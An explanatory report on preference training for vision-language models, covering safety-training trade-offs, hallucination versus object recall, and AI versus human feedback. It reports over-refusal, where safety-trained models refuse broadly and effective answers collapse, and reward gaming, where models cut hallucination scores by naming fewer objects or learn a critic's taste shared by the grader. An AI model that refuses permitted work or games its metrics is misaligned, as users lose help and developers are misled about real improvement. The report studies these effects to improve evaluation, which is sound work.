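| Model and training | MM-SafetyBench, safe (%) | SIUO, safe (%) | SIUO, effective (%) | SIUO, both (%) | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
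|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, none | 53.6 | 43.1 | 49.7 | 9.6 | 84.6 | 59.9 |
| 2B, DPO | 72.3 | 70.7 | 26.3 | 7.2 | 83.4 | 63.0 |
| 2B, GRPO | 68.9 | 67.7 | 28.1 | 5.4 | 92.3 | 59.4 |
| 2B, PrefMind | 61.2 | 44.9 | 50.9 | 14.4 | 86.3 | 63.3 |
| 8B, none | 55.9 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 41.9 | 122.6 | 72.6 |
| 8B, DPO | 67.7 | 53.9 | 83.8 | 43.1 | 115.9 | 67.7 |
| 8B, GRPO | 73.9 | 61.5 | 54.1 | 32.1 | 110.0 | 66.6 |
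| 8B, PrefMind | 69.4 | 56.3 | 86.2 | 44.3 | 128.0 | 73.1 |

With DPO, the 2B model gave far more safe answers on SIUO, but the share of effective answers almost halved. The 8B model lost less on SIUO but became worse at open conversation (LLaVA-Bench) and at tasks that combine several abilities (MM-Vet). GRPO had its worst result on the 4B model, where safe answers rose from 43.7% to 70.7% but effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%. Zou and colleagues suggest that such models refuse too broadly.

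PrefMind avoids most of these losses, partly because it changes the model's safety behaviour less. Its average over eight measures was the best at 4B and 8B, but DPO and GRPO did better at 2B. Nearly half of the 8B model's average gain over the untrained model comes from MM-SafetyBench.

The evidence that discussion itself causes the improvement is mixed. During training of the 4B model, the critic's second verdicts were less accurate than its first, so discussion with the generator sometimes changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Using one model for both roles raised the average by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 for two separate models. At this size, models trained with PPO or GRPO were better than PrefMind's generator at picking the preferred answer, yet their own answers improved less. Developers should therefore test a model's judgement and its answers separately.

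### Reasoning: the answer and the steps

Suppose a chart has bars of 40 and 25, and the question asks for their sum. A model that misreads them as 45 and 20 still answers 65. A program that checks only the final answer would mark this correct, and preference training could then make both misreadings more likely.

Multiple-choice questions make this more common. If a model solves 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it gets 55% right. More than a quarter of those right answers are guesses, and any of them can become the chosen answer in a preference pair.

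Checking the final answer takes less computation than having a critic check each step, and a persuasive explanation can't affect the result. For the chart, a critic checking each step could verify whether the first bar shows 45, much as RLAIF-V checks atomic claims. But a critic that reads charts poorly will make the same mistake as the policy, and errors of logic don't always appear as false statements about the picture.

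Mixed preference optimisation, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed for the InternVL models, checks answers where it can. The policy writes several solutions to a question with a known answer. Solutions that reach that answer are chosen and the others are rejected. For questions without a clear answer, the method cuts off a response partway and has the policy finish it without the image. The original response is chosen and the new version is rejected, since the new version is more likely to contain invented details. Training on the resulting dataset, MMPR, combines a DPO loss with one that scores each response on its own and another that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response. The method needs no critic, but it doesn't check whether a correct solution used valid steps.

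Critic rewards and checkable rewards can also be used in sequence, as in the best-balanced version of LLaVA-Critic-R1. They could also be combined using R1-Reward's formula, which gives a bonus for sound reasoning only if the final result is right. R1-Reward uses this formula to train a judge, but applied to chart questions, it would rank a correct answer with accurate readings above one that was correct by luck.

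RLAIF-V gives some indication of how far training against hallucination helps on reasoning questions. Yu and colleagues compared each model's answers with GPT-4V's in eight categories on the test split of their RefoMB benchmark. The table shows how often the model won on trustworthiness, meaning its answer had fewer hallucinations. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on a larger critic's verdicts and OmniLMM-12B on its own.

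| Category (number of questions) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | After | OmniLMM-12B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine details (61) | 50.0 | 59.8 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| General scene (50) | 31.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| Reading text (28) | 33.9 | 37.5 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| Creative writing (33) | 22.7 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning about relations (38) | 36.8 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 56.6 |
| Reasoning about attributes (32) | 42.2 | 35.9 | 48.4 | 55.7 |
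| Reasoning about events in time (11) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| Logic, code and mathematics (8) | 12.5 | 31.3 | 6.3 | 29.2 |

The 7B model's gains are in perception and creative writing. Weighted by the number of questions, its win rate rose from 39.9% to 50.3% on the three perception categories but stayed at 37.1% on the four reasoning categories. The 12B model improved more in reasoning, from 37.6% to 54.7%, than in perception, from 50.7% to 55.0%.

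This doesn't show that self-feedback teaches reasoning. Questions about relations include where things are and how people are connected, so better perception could explain some of the gain. The measure also counts hallucinations and doesn't check whether the steps are valid. The logic category is too small to tell, with eight questions here and three in the other part of the benchmark. The 7B model's rise from 12.5% to 31.3% amounts to one and a half questions, and its win rate there for overall quality was 0% both before and after training.

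Training for safety can also weaken mathematical reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.2 on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images. The imitation stage lowered its score to 49.8. Further training on SPA-VL lowered it to 47.0, while training on ContraSafe-VL instead raised it to 54.3. Mathematics is therefore worth retesting even if the preference data contains no mathematics problems.

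### Video: judging from a description

A video critic has to follow events across many frames, which takes far more computation than judging one picture. One way to reduce this is to describe the video in words once, then have a language model judge answers against the description. The LLaVA-Hound project (2024) did this with detailed captions written by GPT-4V, then used the judgments to train a video model with DPO. The project reported that the caption-based scores aligned well with the scores GPT-4V gave when shown the frames. This is evidence that the method can approximate GPT-4V's judgments with less computation, but GPT-4V also wrote the captions, so both sets of scores could share its mistakes.

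VLM-RLAIF, from the same year, uses a video model as the critic and gives it detailed descriptions as extra context, so the critic doesn't depend on the text alone. Sun and colleagues similarly gave their reward model captions for still images.

The main drawback of a text-only critic is that it can't confirm anything the description leaves out. Suppose a cat jumps onto a windowsill and knocks over a cup with its tail, but the caption mentions only the jump and the broken cup. The critic marks an answer that correctly mentions the tail as made up, so training favours the vaguer answer. If the caption gets the order of events wrong, the critic rewards answers that repeat the mistake.

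Gaps in the Visual Genome labels caused the same problem for still images. Better descriptions reduce such errors, but they take a lot of work. RefoMB has only 120 images, and for each one GPT-4V wrote descriptions from six different prompts, GPT-4 merged them, and people revised the result in at least three rounds. Describing a video with the same care would mean covering its objects and also what moves, when and why.

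Developers can test a video critic by reversing the order of the frames. This should change its verdict on a claim such as "the cat jumped before the cup fell", but not its verdict on the cat's colour. A critic that works only from a caption will give the same verdicts whichever way the video runs.

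## Testing whether the trained model has improved

Preference training almost always lowers a model's hallucination rate, but a lower rate doesn't prove that the model's perception has improved. Suppose a model describes 100 photographs and mentions 300 objects, 45 of which aren't there, for a hallucination rate of 15%. If it instead stops each description after the obvious objects, it might mention 200, 10 of which aren't there. The rate drops to 5%, but the model's perception hasn't changed, and it correctly mentions 65 fewer objects.

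Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, call this risk suppression. On three 7B models, they tested six methods that change how a model picks its words without further training. Hallucination and object recall tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports the same tendency on AMBER, where most of the methods it compared lowered object recall. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since two of the six methods Fazli and colleagues tested cut hallucination on CHAIR and kept recall. They didn't test models trained on preferences.

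### Four trained models that mention fewer objects

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Hansang Lee (2026) ran that test on four public models, all trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B: RLAIF-V, CSR, HA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO. CHAIR-DPO learned from preferences based on the CHAIR metric itself. Each model described 500 COCO photographs and AMBER's 1,004 images in detail.

| Model | CHAIR-i (%) | Object recall (%) | Object F1 (%) | Words | Kinds of object named | AMBER CHAIR (%) | AMBER recall (%) |
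|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.39 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 89.7 | 3.2 | 7.50 | 51.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 2.2 | 3.04 | 50.0 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 2.1 | 3.12 | 46.6 |
| CSR | 5.49 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 2.2 | 4.41 | 45.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 83.5 | 2.8 | 6.61 | 49.8 |

All four models hallucinate less after training, but their recall also falls. RLAIF-V's descriptions are slightly longer than the original model's but mention one fewer kind of object on average. Its training scored answers by the number of rejected claims, which rewards leaving things out. That can't fully explain the drop in recall, because CSR and CHAIR-DPO don't use that count and lost even more.

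CHAIR-i also falls when a description repeats the names of objects that are really in the image. If a description mentions a cat four times and an invented cup once, its CHAIR-i is 1/5, or 20%. With eight mentions of the cat it would be 11%, even though the objects and the error are the same. In Lee's tests, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated an object the description had already named. Lee therefore also counted each object once per description. On that measure, RLAIF-V's hallucination rate fell from 26.4% to 7.4%.

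Object F1 combines this stricter measure with recall. Precision *P* is the share of named objects that are really in the photograph, *R* is recall, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The original model has a *P* of 73.6 and an *R* of 80.5, so its F1 is 76.9. RLAIF-V has a *P* of 92.6 and an *R* of 68.4, so its F1 is 78.7. To estimate how much the choice of photographs might affect such a difference, Lee resampled the images 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. For RLAIF-V's gain of 1.8 points, this range runs from −0.01 to 4.0. None of the four models shows a significant gain in F1. On a second set of 500 COCO photographs, CSR was significantly worse than the original, by 2.0 points.

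F1 treats missing an object and inventing one as roughly equal faults. For someone who relies on a description to act safely, an invented object may be much worse, and by that standard RLAIF-V is a clear improvement. Comparing the two models at the same level of recall avoids having to decide how much worse one fault is than the other.

### Making the original model stop early

A model ends its description by choosing a special end-of-text token. Lee made the original LLaVA-1.5-7B more likely to choose it and measured what that alone achieves:

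1. The original model describes every image with greedy decoding, which means it always picks the most probable next token. At each step Lee records the log-probability of the end token and of the best alternative.
2. Adding a constant *b* to the end token's score cuts the description at the first step where the end token catches up. If the end token has a log-probability of −3.2 after the second sentence and the best alternative has −0.2, any *b* of 3 or more ends the description there, unless it has already ended.
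3. The text before the cut doesn't change, so a single run gives the result for every positive *b*. Plotting hallucination against recall for all of them produces a stopping curve.
4. Lee finds the *b* at which the original model's recall equals the trained model's, and compares their hallucination rates at that point.

To avoid fitting *b* to the quirks of particular images, Lee chose it on one half of the images and made the comparison on the other half, then swapped the halves. Lee did this for five random splits.

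RLAIF-V lowered CHAIR-i by 11.00 points, from 14.39 to 3.39. Stopping the original model early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall lowered its CHAIR-i to about 7.65, still 4.26 points above RLAIF-V's. Early stopping therefore reproduces (11.00 − 4.26)/11.00 = 61% of the gain.

| Model | Fall in CHAIR-i (points) | Left at equal recall (95% interval) | Reproduced by stopping early (%) | Same, second COCO set (%) | Same, AMBER (%) |
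|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00 | 4.26 (2.62 to 6.08) | 61 | 58 | 20 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 77 | 61 | 64 |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 86 | 74 | 103 |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 | −1.49 (−4.40 to 1.30) | unclear | unclear | unclear |

HA-DPO's gain is too small to divide up reliably. RLAIF-V's 61% on the COCO photographs has an interval of 48% to 74%, and its 20% on AMBER has an interval of 6% to 37%. The AMBER figure is lower because RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of recall there, compared with 12.1 on COCO. On AMBER, CSR did no better than the original model with its output cut short.

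Checking the descriptions' length would have missed nearly all of this. When Lee matched word count instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of any model's gain and none of RLAIF-V's.

### What the trained models learned

The 61% does not measure how much of RLAIF-V's improvement is fake. The original model reaches the same recall, naming as many true objects as RLAIF-V, but in descriptions of about 52 words rather than 93. Lee makes no claim about what caused the change.

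The trained models leave objects out even when they are made to write longer descriptions. Lee tested this by lowering the end token's score, which should have brought the missing objects back if the models had only learned to stop sooner. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost recall on the COCO photographs before too many descriptions hit the length limit. Between 94% and 96% of the added mentions repeated kinds of object that the description had already mentioned. In one case, RLAIF-V had named a cake, a tie and the people, and then added a sentence about the lovely moment between the bride and groom as they enjoyed their cake.

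Another of Lee's experiments gives the best evidence that RLAIF-V also uses the image differently. Lee took the original model's descriptions and calculated the probability each trained model assigned to every object word in them. RLAIF-V's training had lowered the log-probability of false objects by 6.92 nats on average, and that of true objects by 2.70. This gap of about 4.2 nats shrank to 0.85 when the model was given the wrong photograph, so most of it depends on the image. For the other three models, the gap was less than 0.6 nats and was no wider with the right photograph than with the wrong one. RLAIF-V has learned to tell true objects from false ones, but it has also become less likely to mention either, since a drop of 2.70 nats makes a true object about 15 times less likely at the same point in the description.

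### Putting the missing objects back

Nearly half of the objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss appear in the original model's description of the same photograph. Lee uses this to add missing objects back without further training. The original and trained models both describe the image, and a program lists the objects that appear only in the original model's description. If the original model gave the first word of an object's name a high enough probability, the program adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" to the trained model's description. Lee chose a threshold that returned recall to its original level on the first set of photographs, then tested the same threshold on the second set.

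There, RLAIF-V's recall rose from 66.4% to 79.2%, close to the original model's 80.1%. Its hallucination rate, counting each object once, rose from 8.4% to 21.6%, still 5.2 points below the original's. CHAIR-DPO and CSR kept advantages of only 1.9 and 1.1 points.

This is hard to recommend as a product feature. According to the labels, 55% of the 444 objects that the program added to RLAIF-V's descriptions weren't in the image. In a photograph of a truck, it restored the truck but also added a car and a fire hydrant that the original model had hallucinated. The method relies only on the original model's confidence and never checks an object against the image. A stricter threshold, set to recover half the lost recall, worked better. It gave RLAIF-V a recall of 72.3% with 12.1% hallucination, compared with 17.5% for the original model when its descriptions were cut short to match that recall.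 A natural next step would be to have a critic verify each candidate object.

### How far the result extends

Every model in Lee's study comes from the same 2023 base model and was tested with greedy decoding and a single prompt. Both sets of photographs come from COCO. The study covers only objects, so it doesn't show whether training improved how the models describe colours, positions or numbers. With random sampling, each point on the curve would need a separate run.

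The original model can also do better than it does with early stopping. When Lee asked it for a brief description instead of a detailed one, its recall barely fell, from 80.5% to 79.0%, while CHAIR-i dropped from 14.39 to 11.46. The detailed description had a CHAIR-i of 13.15 when cut short at the same recall. The difference between 11.46 and 13.15 isn't statistically significant on the COCO photographs, but the equivalent difference on AMBER is. A better-chosen prompt might therefore reproduce more of the training gain than early stopping does.

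Newer models still hallucinate objects. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AMBER CHAIR of 5.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, not far below the 7.8 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The paper's training method, which uses human-corrected answers, lowered the newer model's figure to 2.9. A comparison at equal recall would show how much of that drop comes from naming fewer objects.

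### Losses on other tests

Training that reduces hallucinations can also weaken a model's other abilities. Yu and colleagues concluded that RLAIF-V's training doesn't reduce performance on other tasks, because the 7B model's MMStar score rose by 2.1 points. Xiong and colleagues tested the same model more widely when they compared it with LLaVA-Critic. RLAIF-V's training lowered the model's MME perception score from 1510.7 to 1362.7, its MME cognition score from 348.2 to 302.9, and its MM-Vet score by 4.4 points. The model did better in open conversation, where its score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild rose from 63.4 to 72.7.

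Part of the loss on MME may come from the trained model answering "yes" less often. In one part of POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, Lee found that RLAIF-V answered "yes" 33.5% of the time, down from 40.6% for the original model, and its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. When Lee shifted the original model's threshold so that it answered "yes" as often as RLAIF-V, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of RLAIF-V's on every part of the test. MME also consists of yes-or-no questions, so the same change could lower scores there. It can't explain the loss on MM-Vet, which calls for open-ended answers.

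MMStar uses multiple-choice questions, so a model's reluctance to say yes should affect its score less. Lee's retest of RLAIF-V found a gain of 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.7. The interval includes both zero and the gain Yu and colleagues reported.

In the VLFeedback paper, Li and colleagues found losses in three earlier projects. LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT, and the other two from LLaVA-1.5.

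| Test | LLaVA-SFT | LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-1.5 | POVID | HA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1315.7 | 1203.3 | 1510.7 | 1423.9 | 1502.6 |
| MME cognition | 260.0 | 273.2 | 316.1 | 334.6 | 313.9 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 2.69 | 2.24 |
| MM-Vet | 29.4 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| MathVista | 25.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| MMMU | 33.1 | 30.6 | 35.3 | 34.0 | 34.9 |

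These losses also occurred in LLaVA-RLHF, which learned from human preferences. Its perception score fell by 112 points and its MMMU score by 2.5. POVID lost 87 points on perception but improved on cognition and MM-Vet. HA-DPO changed little, and its MMHal-Bench score got worse, although Li and colleagues list it among the methods that reduce hallucination. Silkie, whose critic also scored helpfulness, improved on all six measures. RLAIF-V's critic rewarded only avoiding false claims, which may be why the model's other abilities declined.

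Methods that don't change the model's weights have a similar problem. In tests by Fazli and colleagues, only two of 18 combinations of method and model gained more than one point on MMStar's questions about fine detail, and most lost accuracy. One method raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points and lowered its science score by 10.4, changes that an average over all the categories would mostly have hidden.

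### When the critic and the grader are related

Evaluation can be circular when the critic and the benchmark grader come from the same model family. Suppose the critic is a commercial model that slightly favors long, confident answers. It marks them as chosen, and training makes the policy write more of them. If the grader favors them too, the policy's score can rise even if people see no improvement.

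LLaVA-Critic's training data included GPT-4o's scores under the grading instructions of seven benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues later used the critic to train LLaVA-OneVision and tested the resulting model on six benchmarks. Four of these, including MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-in-the-Wild, were among the seven, and all four use GPT models as graders. The training images and questions didn't overlap with the tests, so the model hadn't learned the answers, but it had learned from a critic that imitates GPT-4o's scoring under the same grading instructions.

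The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. After training with LLaVA-Critic, the model's score on WildVision-Bench, where a GPT model compares answers, rose from 20.4 to 29.2. On MMStar, which has fixed correct answers, its score rose only from 33.3 to 34.2, and its perception score on MME dropped by ten points. An improvement in conversation would produce the same pattern, because tests with fixed answers hardly measure conversation. Blind ratings by people could distinguish between the two explanations.

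RLAIF-V avoids the most direct form of the problem because its verdicts came from open models. But its developers' own benchmark, RefoMB, compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4V, which also drafted the image descriptions that the GPT-4 grader relies on. Any mistakes that people missed when they corrected the drafts would tend to favour GPT-4V's answers, so GPT-4V's dual role probably works against RLAIF-V.

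CHAIR-DPO uses the same metric for its training reward and its test. Its CHAIR-i fell by 10.49 points, compared with 11.00 for RLAIF-V. When the models were compared at equal recall, CHAIR-DPO kept less of its improvement than RLAIF-V did on the first COCO set and on AMBER, but nearly as much on the second COCO set.

CHAIR and AMBER need no AI grader, so they avoid the circularity of using AI both to judge the training data and to grade the trained model. But a model can still score well on them by saying less, as the recall results show.

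### How reliable the graders are

Yu and colleagues checked two AI-graded benchmarks against human judgement. They collected answers from six models, paired them, and sampled 100 of the grader's verdicts from each benchmark. People agreed with 85 of the verdicts on MMHal-Bench and 96 on RefoMB. With samples of this size, the true agreement rates could be about 77% to 91% for MMHal-Bench and 90% to 98% for RefoMB.

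The difference is probably because RefoMB's grader receives a long description of each image, while MMHal-Bench's receives only a reference answer and a list of objects. MMHal-Bench also scores each answer separately, and 34 of its 100 comparisons ended in a tie, compared with nine on RefoMB.

Both figures may overstate the agreement to expect when the improvement is small. The annotators marked an existing verdict as right or wrong, which makes it easy to accept a doubtful one. The six models also ranged from LLaVA-1.5 to GPT-4V, so many of the pairs must have been easier to judge than two versions of the same model.

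Small test sets add uncertainty. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so a hallucination rate near 32% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. RLAIF-V's drop of 31 points is far too large to be due to chance. HA-DPO's drop from 63.5% to 60.4% in the same tests amounts to three answers, which is too small a difference for the grader to measure reliably, since people disagree with it on 15 of 100 comparisons.

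Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. On MMHal-Bench, Yu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a score of 1.86, while Xiong and colleagues, who had to use a different version of the grader, gave it 1.94. Li and colleagues reported 2.42 for LLaVA-1.5. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is twice the gain Li and colleagues found for POVID.

POVID also shows why published models are worth retesting. Its developers reported that training cut CHAIR-s, the share of captions with an invented object, by more than half. When Lee tested the public version, CHAIR-s instead rose from 47.2 to 58.0, and false object mentions on AMBER also increased. Different prompts, length limits or versions of the model could explain the discrepancy.

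### Symptoms, causes and tests

The causes in this table are the likeliest ones given the evidence so far. Several can occur together.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and object recall both fall | The model names fewer objects, perhaps because the critic counted only errors | Compare with the base model stopped early at the same recall |
| Descriptions stay long but name fewer kinds of object | Repetition, or remarks about mood | Count each object once per description |
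| Accuracy on yes-or-no questions shifts | The model says no more readily | Report the share of "yes" answers, and shift the base model's threshold to match |
| General scores fall while hallucination improves | The preference data covered one criterion or too few tasks | Break the scores down by task, and check whether answers still follow the required format |
| Scores rise on AI-graded tests only | The policy has learned the critic's taste, and the grader shares it | Regrade with a model from another family, and have people rate a blind sample |
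| Results barely change when the image is wrong | The policy has learned wording that suits any image | Compare the probabilities of true and false objects with the right and wrong image |
| The reward rises while people's ratings fall | Reward over-optimisation | Go back to an earlier version and rate several versions from the same run |
| A published gain doesn't reappear | Different prompts, decoding settings or grader version | Run the base and trained models together under one set-up |

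### What to measure before release

For a model trained to hallucinate less, a reasonable minimum is:

1. **The base and trained models side by side.** Use the same prompts, decoding settings and grader version for both, and save the answers so that another grader can mark them later.
2. **Hallucination together with recall.** Report the hallucination rate, object recall, the number of different objects per description and the average length. AMBER provides the first two with no AI grader.
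3. **The gain at equal recall.** With greedy decoding this takes almost no extra computing, because the base model has to describe the images anyway. The developer only has to save the end token's probability and the best alternative's at each step.
4. **Yes-or-no accuracy with the share of "yes" answers.**
5. **General ability, task by task.** Include at least one test with fixed answers and one with open answers, and cover reading text and mathematics. If the preference data included safety prompts, add a test of over-refusal.
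6. **Human ratings.** Have people compare about 200 pairs of answers to prompts like those the model will receive in use, without knowing which model wrote which. They should judge truth and usefulness separately. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.
7. **An interval for every difference.** Resampling the test images, as Lee did, works for all of these measures.

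## How AI feedback compares with human feedback

AI labels cost far less than human labels, but developers also need to know whether they produce an equally good VLM. Three studies have compared the two by training the same model on each kind of feedback, and AI feedback gave better results on most of their measures. In every study, however, the two sets of labels also covered different answers or came from judges built on models of different strength. These differences may explain more of the results than whether the labeller was a person or an AI.

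### How the human projects collected feedback

For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues set aside 10,000 of LLaVA's training conversations and had their own fine-tuned model write new versions of the last reply. Crowdworkers then compared two versions at a time, putting accuracy before helpfulness. After training, the 7B model improved most at reasoning. On LLaVA-Bench, which rates answers relative to those of text-only GPT-4, its score rose from 95.0 to 109.5 on complex questions and from 74.6 to 79.0 on detailed descriptions.

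LLaVA-RLHF still embellished after training on human feedback. When Sun and colleagues asked it where a photograph was taken, it named George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston and cited a large sign with the airport's name. According to the reference answer, the visible slogan was "Welcome to Houston, Texas", which doesn't identify the airport. Sun and colleagues present the reply as an example of greater helpfulness.

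In the RLHF-V project, Yu and colleagues argue that ranking whole answers wastes much of what annotators know. In their example, two descriptions of a clock tower give the time as 11:50 and about 11:20. Each has merits and faults, so annotators struggle to choose between them. Neither contains the right time, so the policy can't learn it whichever one they prefer. RLHF-V's annotators instead rewrote the false passages, changing the time to 15:26 in both.

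The 1,400 corrected answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages, so most of the text in a pair is identical. To concentrate training on the corrections, Yu and colleagues changed how DPO calculates an answer's log-probability:

log *P*(*y*) = (1/*N*) × (sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens)

Each sum is over the tokens' log-probabilities, γ is 5, and *N* is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. In an answer with 54 unchanged and 10 corrected tokens, the corrections get 50/104, or 48%, of the weight, compared with 16% if all tokens were weighted equally.

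They trained Muffin, a 13B VLM that had also written the original answers. Before the preference stage, they fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images, with human answers. The table shows the percentage of MHumanEval answers in which people found each type of error.

| Version of Muffin | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
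| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| VQAv2, then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| VQAv2, then weighted DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Yu and colleagues report that RLHF-V cut hallucination by 34.8%, but this figure covers only errors about objects. The number of answers with any hallucination fell by 26%, from 109 of 146 to 81, and half of that drop came from VQAv2. The human corrections seem responsible for all of the improvement on objects, since VQAv2 alone brought none. Giving corrected passages extra weight made little difference overall, with 81 answers containing hallucinations compared with 84 for ordinary DPO.

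RLHF-V is also less prone than other models to inventing objects that usually belong in a scene. Yu and colleagues took the ten most common objects in living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, and compared how often each model invented them in the matching scene and across all images. The rate in the matching scene was 9.2 percentage points higher for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 points higher for GPT-4V and 1.7 points higher for RLHF-V.

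After RLHF-V training, Muffin's conversation score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its score for detailed descriptions fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and its reasoning score from 97.7 to 91.6. LLaVA-RLHF improved on all three. This difference is consistent with the instructions given to annotators. LLaVA-RLHF's annotators compared responses on helpfulness when they were equally accurate, while RLHF-V's only corrected false passages.

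Yu and colleagues also trained their model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings, and it reached a similar hallucination rate when trained on only 200 corrected answers instead. They credit clearer labels and more direct feedback. But people corrected answers written by Muffin and ranked answers written by a LLaVA model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from correcting instead of ranking.

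### AI labels on the human dataset's prompts

Several of the same researchers later developed RLAIF-V and compared it with RLHF-V, their own human-feedback dataset. In the experiment described earlier, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained the first on the model's own answers to RLHF-V's prompts. For the second, they replaced the chosen answers with human-corrected ones. They trained the third on the original RLHF-V pairs. LLaVA-NeXT supplied the AI feedback.

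| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination (%) | Object HalBench, false mentions (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | AMBER F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5 | 27.8 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Human-corrected | Other models' | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| Human-corrected | The policy's | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 | 83.0 |
| The policy's | The policy's | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 | 86.1 |

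AI feedback reduced the response-level hallucination rate to 10.1%, compared with 28.5% for human data. Using human-corrected text for only the chosen answers raised the rate to 25.7%, an increase equal to 85% of the gap. The main disadvantage of the human data therefore seems to be that the model being trained did not write the chosen answers.

In the public version of the RLHF-V dataset, Muffin generated 38.7% of the answers that people corrected, the original LLaVA generated 28.8%, and three other models generated the rest. To see whether these models make similar mistakes, Yu and colleagues compared their scores on the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. The correlation with LLaVA-1.5's scores was −0.09 for Muffin and −0.08 for the original LLaVA, compared with 0.81 for OmniLMM.

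These correlations are rough because they cover only eight question types, and two models with similar scores can still make different mistakes. They support the researchers' explanation that the human corrections address errors LLaVA-1.5 seldom makes. The result is good evidence for collecting new feedback on the model being trained, which AI makes affordable. It doesn't show that a person would have labelled LLaVA-1.5's answers less accurately than LLaVA-NeXT did.

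### Equal numbers of human and AI pairs

Li and colleagues compared human and AI data by training Qwen-VL-Chat on either RLHF-V's 1,400 human preference pairs or 1,400 AI preference pairs from VLFeedback. For the AI set, they drew prompts at random and paired the answer GPT-4V had ranked highest with the one it had ranked lowest.

The AI pairs clearly raised the model's MME perception score and also improved its MM-Vet score, while its MME cognition and MMHal-Bench scores stayed about the same. The human pairs improved MMHal-Bench but lowered MME cognition and MM-Vet. Li and colleagues attribute this to the narrow scope of RLHF-V, whose annotators corrected only hallucinations because human labelling is so slow.

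That explanation is plausible, but it has more to do with the choice of prompts and criteria than with the labeller. VLFeedback covers more kinds of prompt, and GPT-4V judged answers on more than accuracy. People following the same instructions on the same prompts might have produced equally broad data. The experiment also gave neither dataset the advantage of on-policy answers, since VLFeedback's answers came from 12 models and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote only 4.9% of those in the public RLHF-V dataset.

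The gain on MM-Vet from 1,400 pairs is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper. When Li and colleagues trained on a fifth of VLFeedback, about 16,000 prompts, the model scored 45.1, slightly below the untrained model's 45.7. Keeping only the best and worst answers may have made the smaller set cleaner, or the gain may be partly chance.

### A trained critic against a human-trained reward model

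Xiong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the feedback source. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote five answers to each prompt from LLaVA-RLHF, and a judge picked the best and worst to form a preference pair. The judge was LLaVA-Critic-7B in one run, the reward model that Sun and colleagues had trained on human comparisons in another, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B without critic training in a third. Each run had three rounds of DPO.

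| Test | Before training | Untrained judge | Human-trained reward model | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 90.7 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 100.3 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 67.8 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.6 |
| WildVision-Bench | 54.0 | 66.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| LiveBench | 77.1 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| Video captioning | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.19 | 3.79 | 4.01 | 3.91 |

LLaVA-Critic beat the human-trained reward model on five of the six tests and lost on MMHal-Bench, the one devoted to hallucination. Both the wins and the loss were narrow compared with the improvement from training itself. The 0.10 difference on MMHal-Bench is about ten points in total over 96 questions, each worth up to six. Most of these tests use GPT models as graders, which could favour a critic trained to reproduce GPT-4o's scores.

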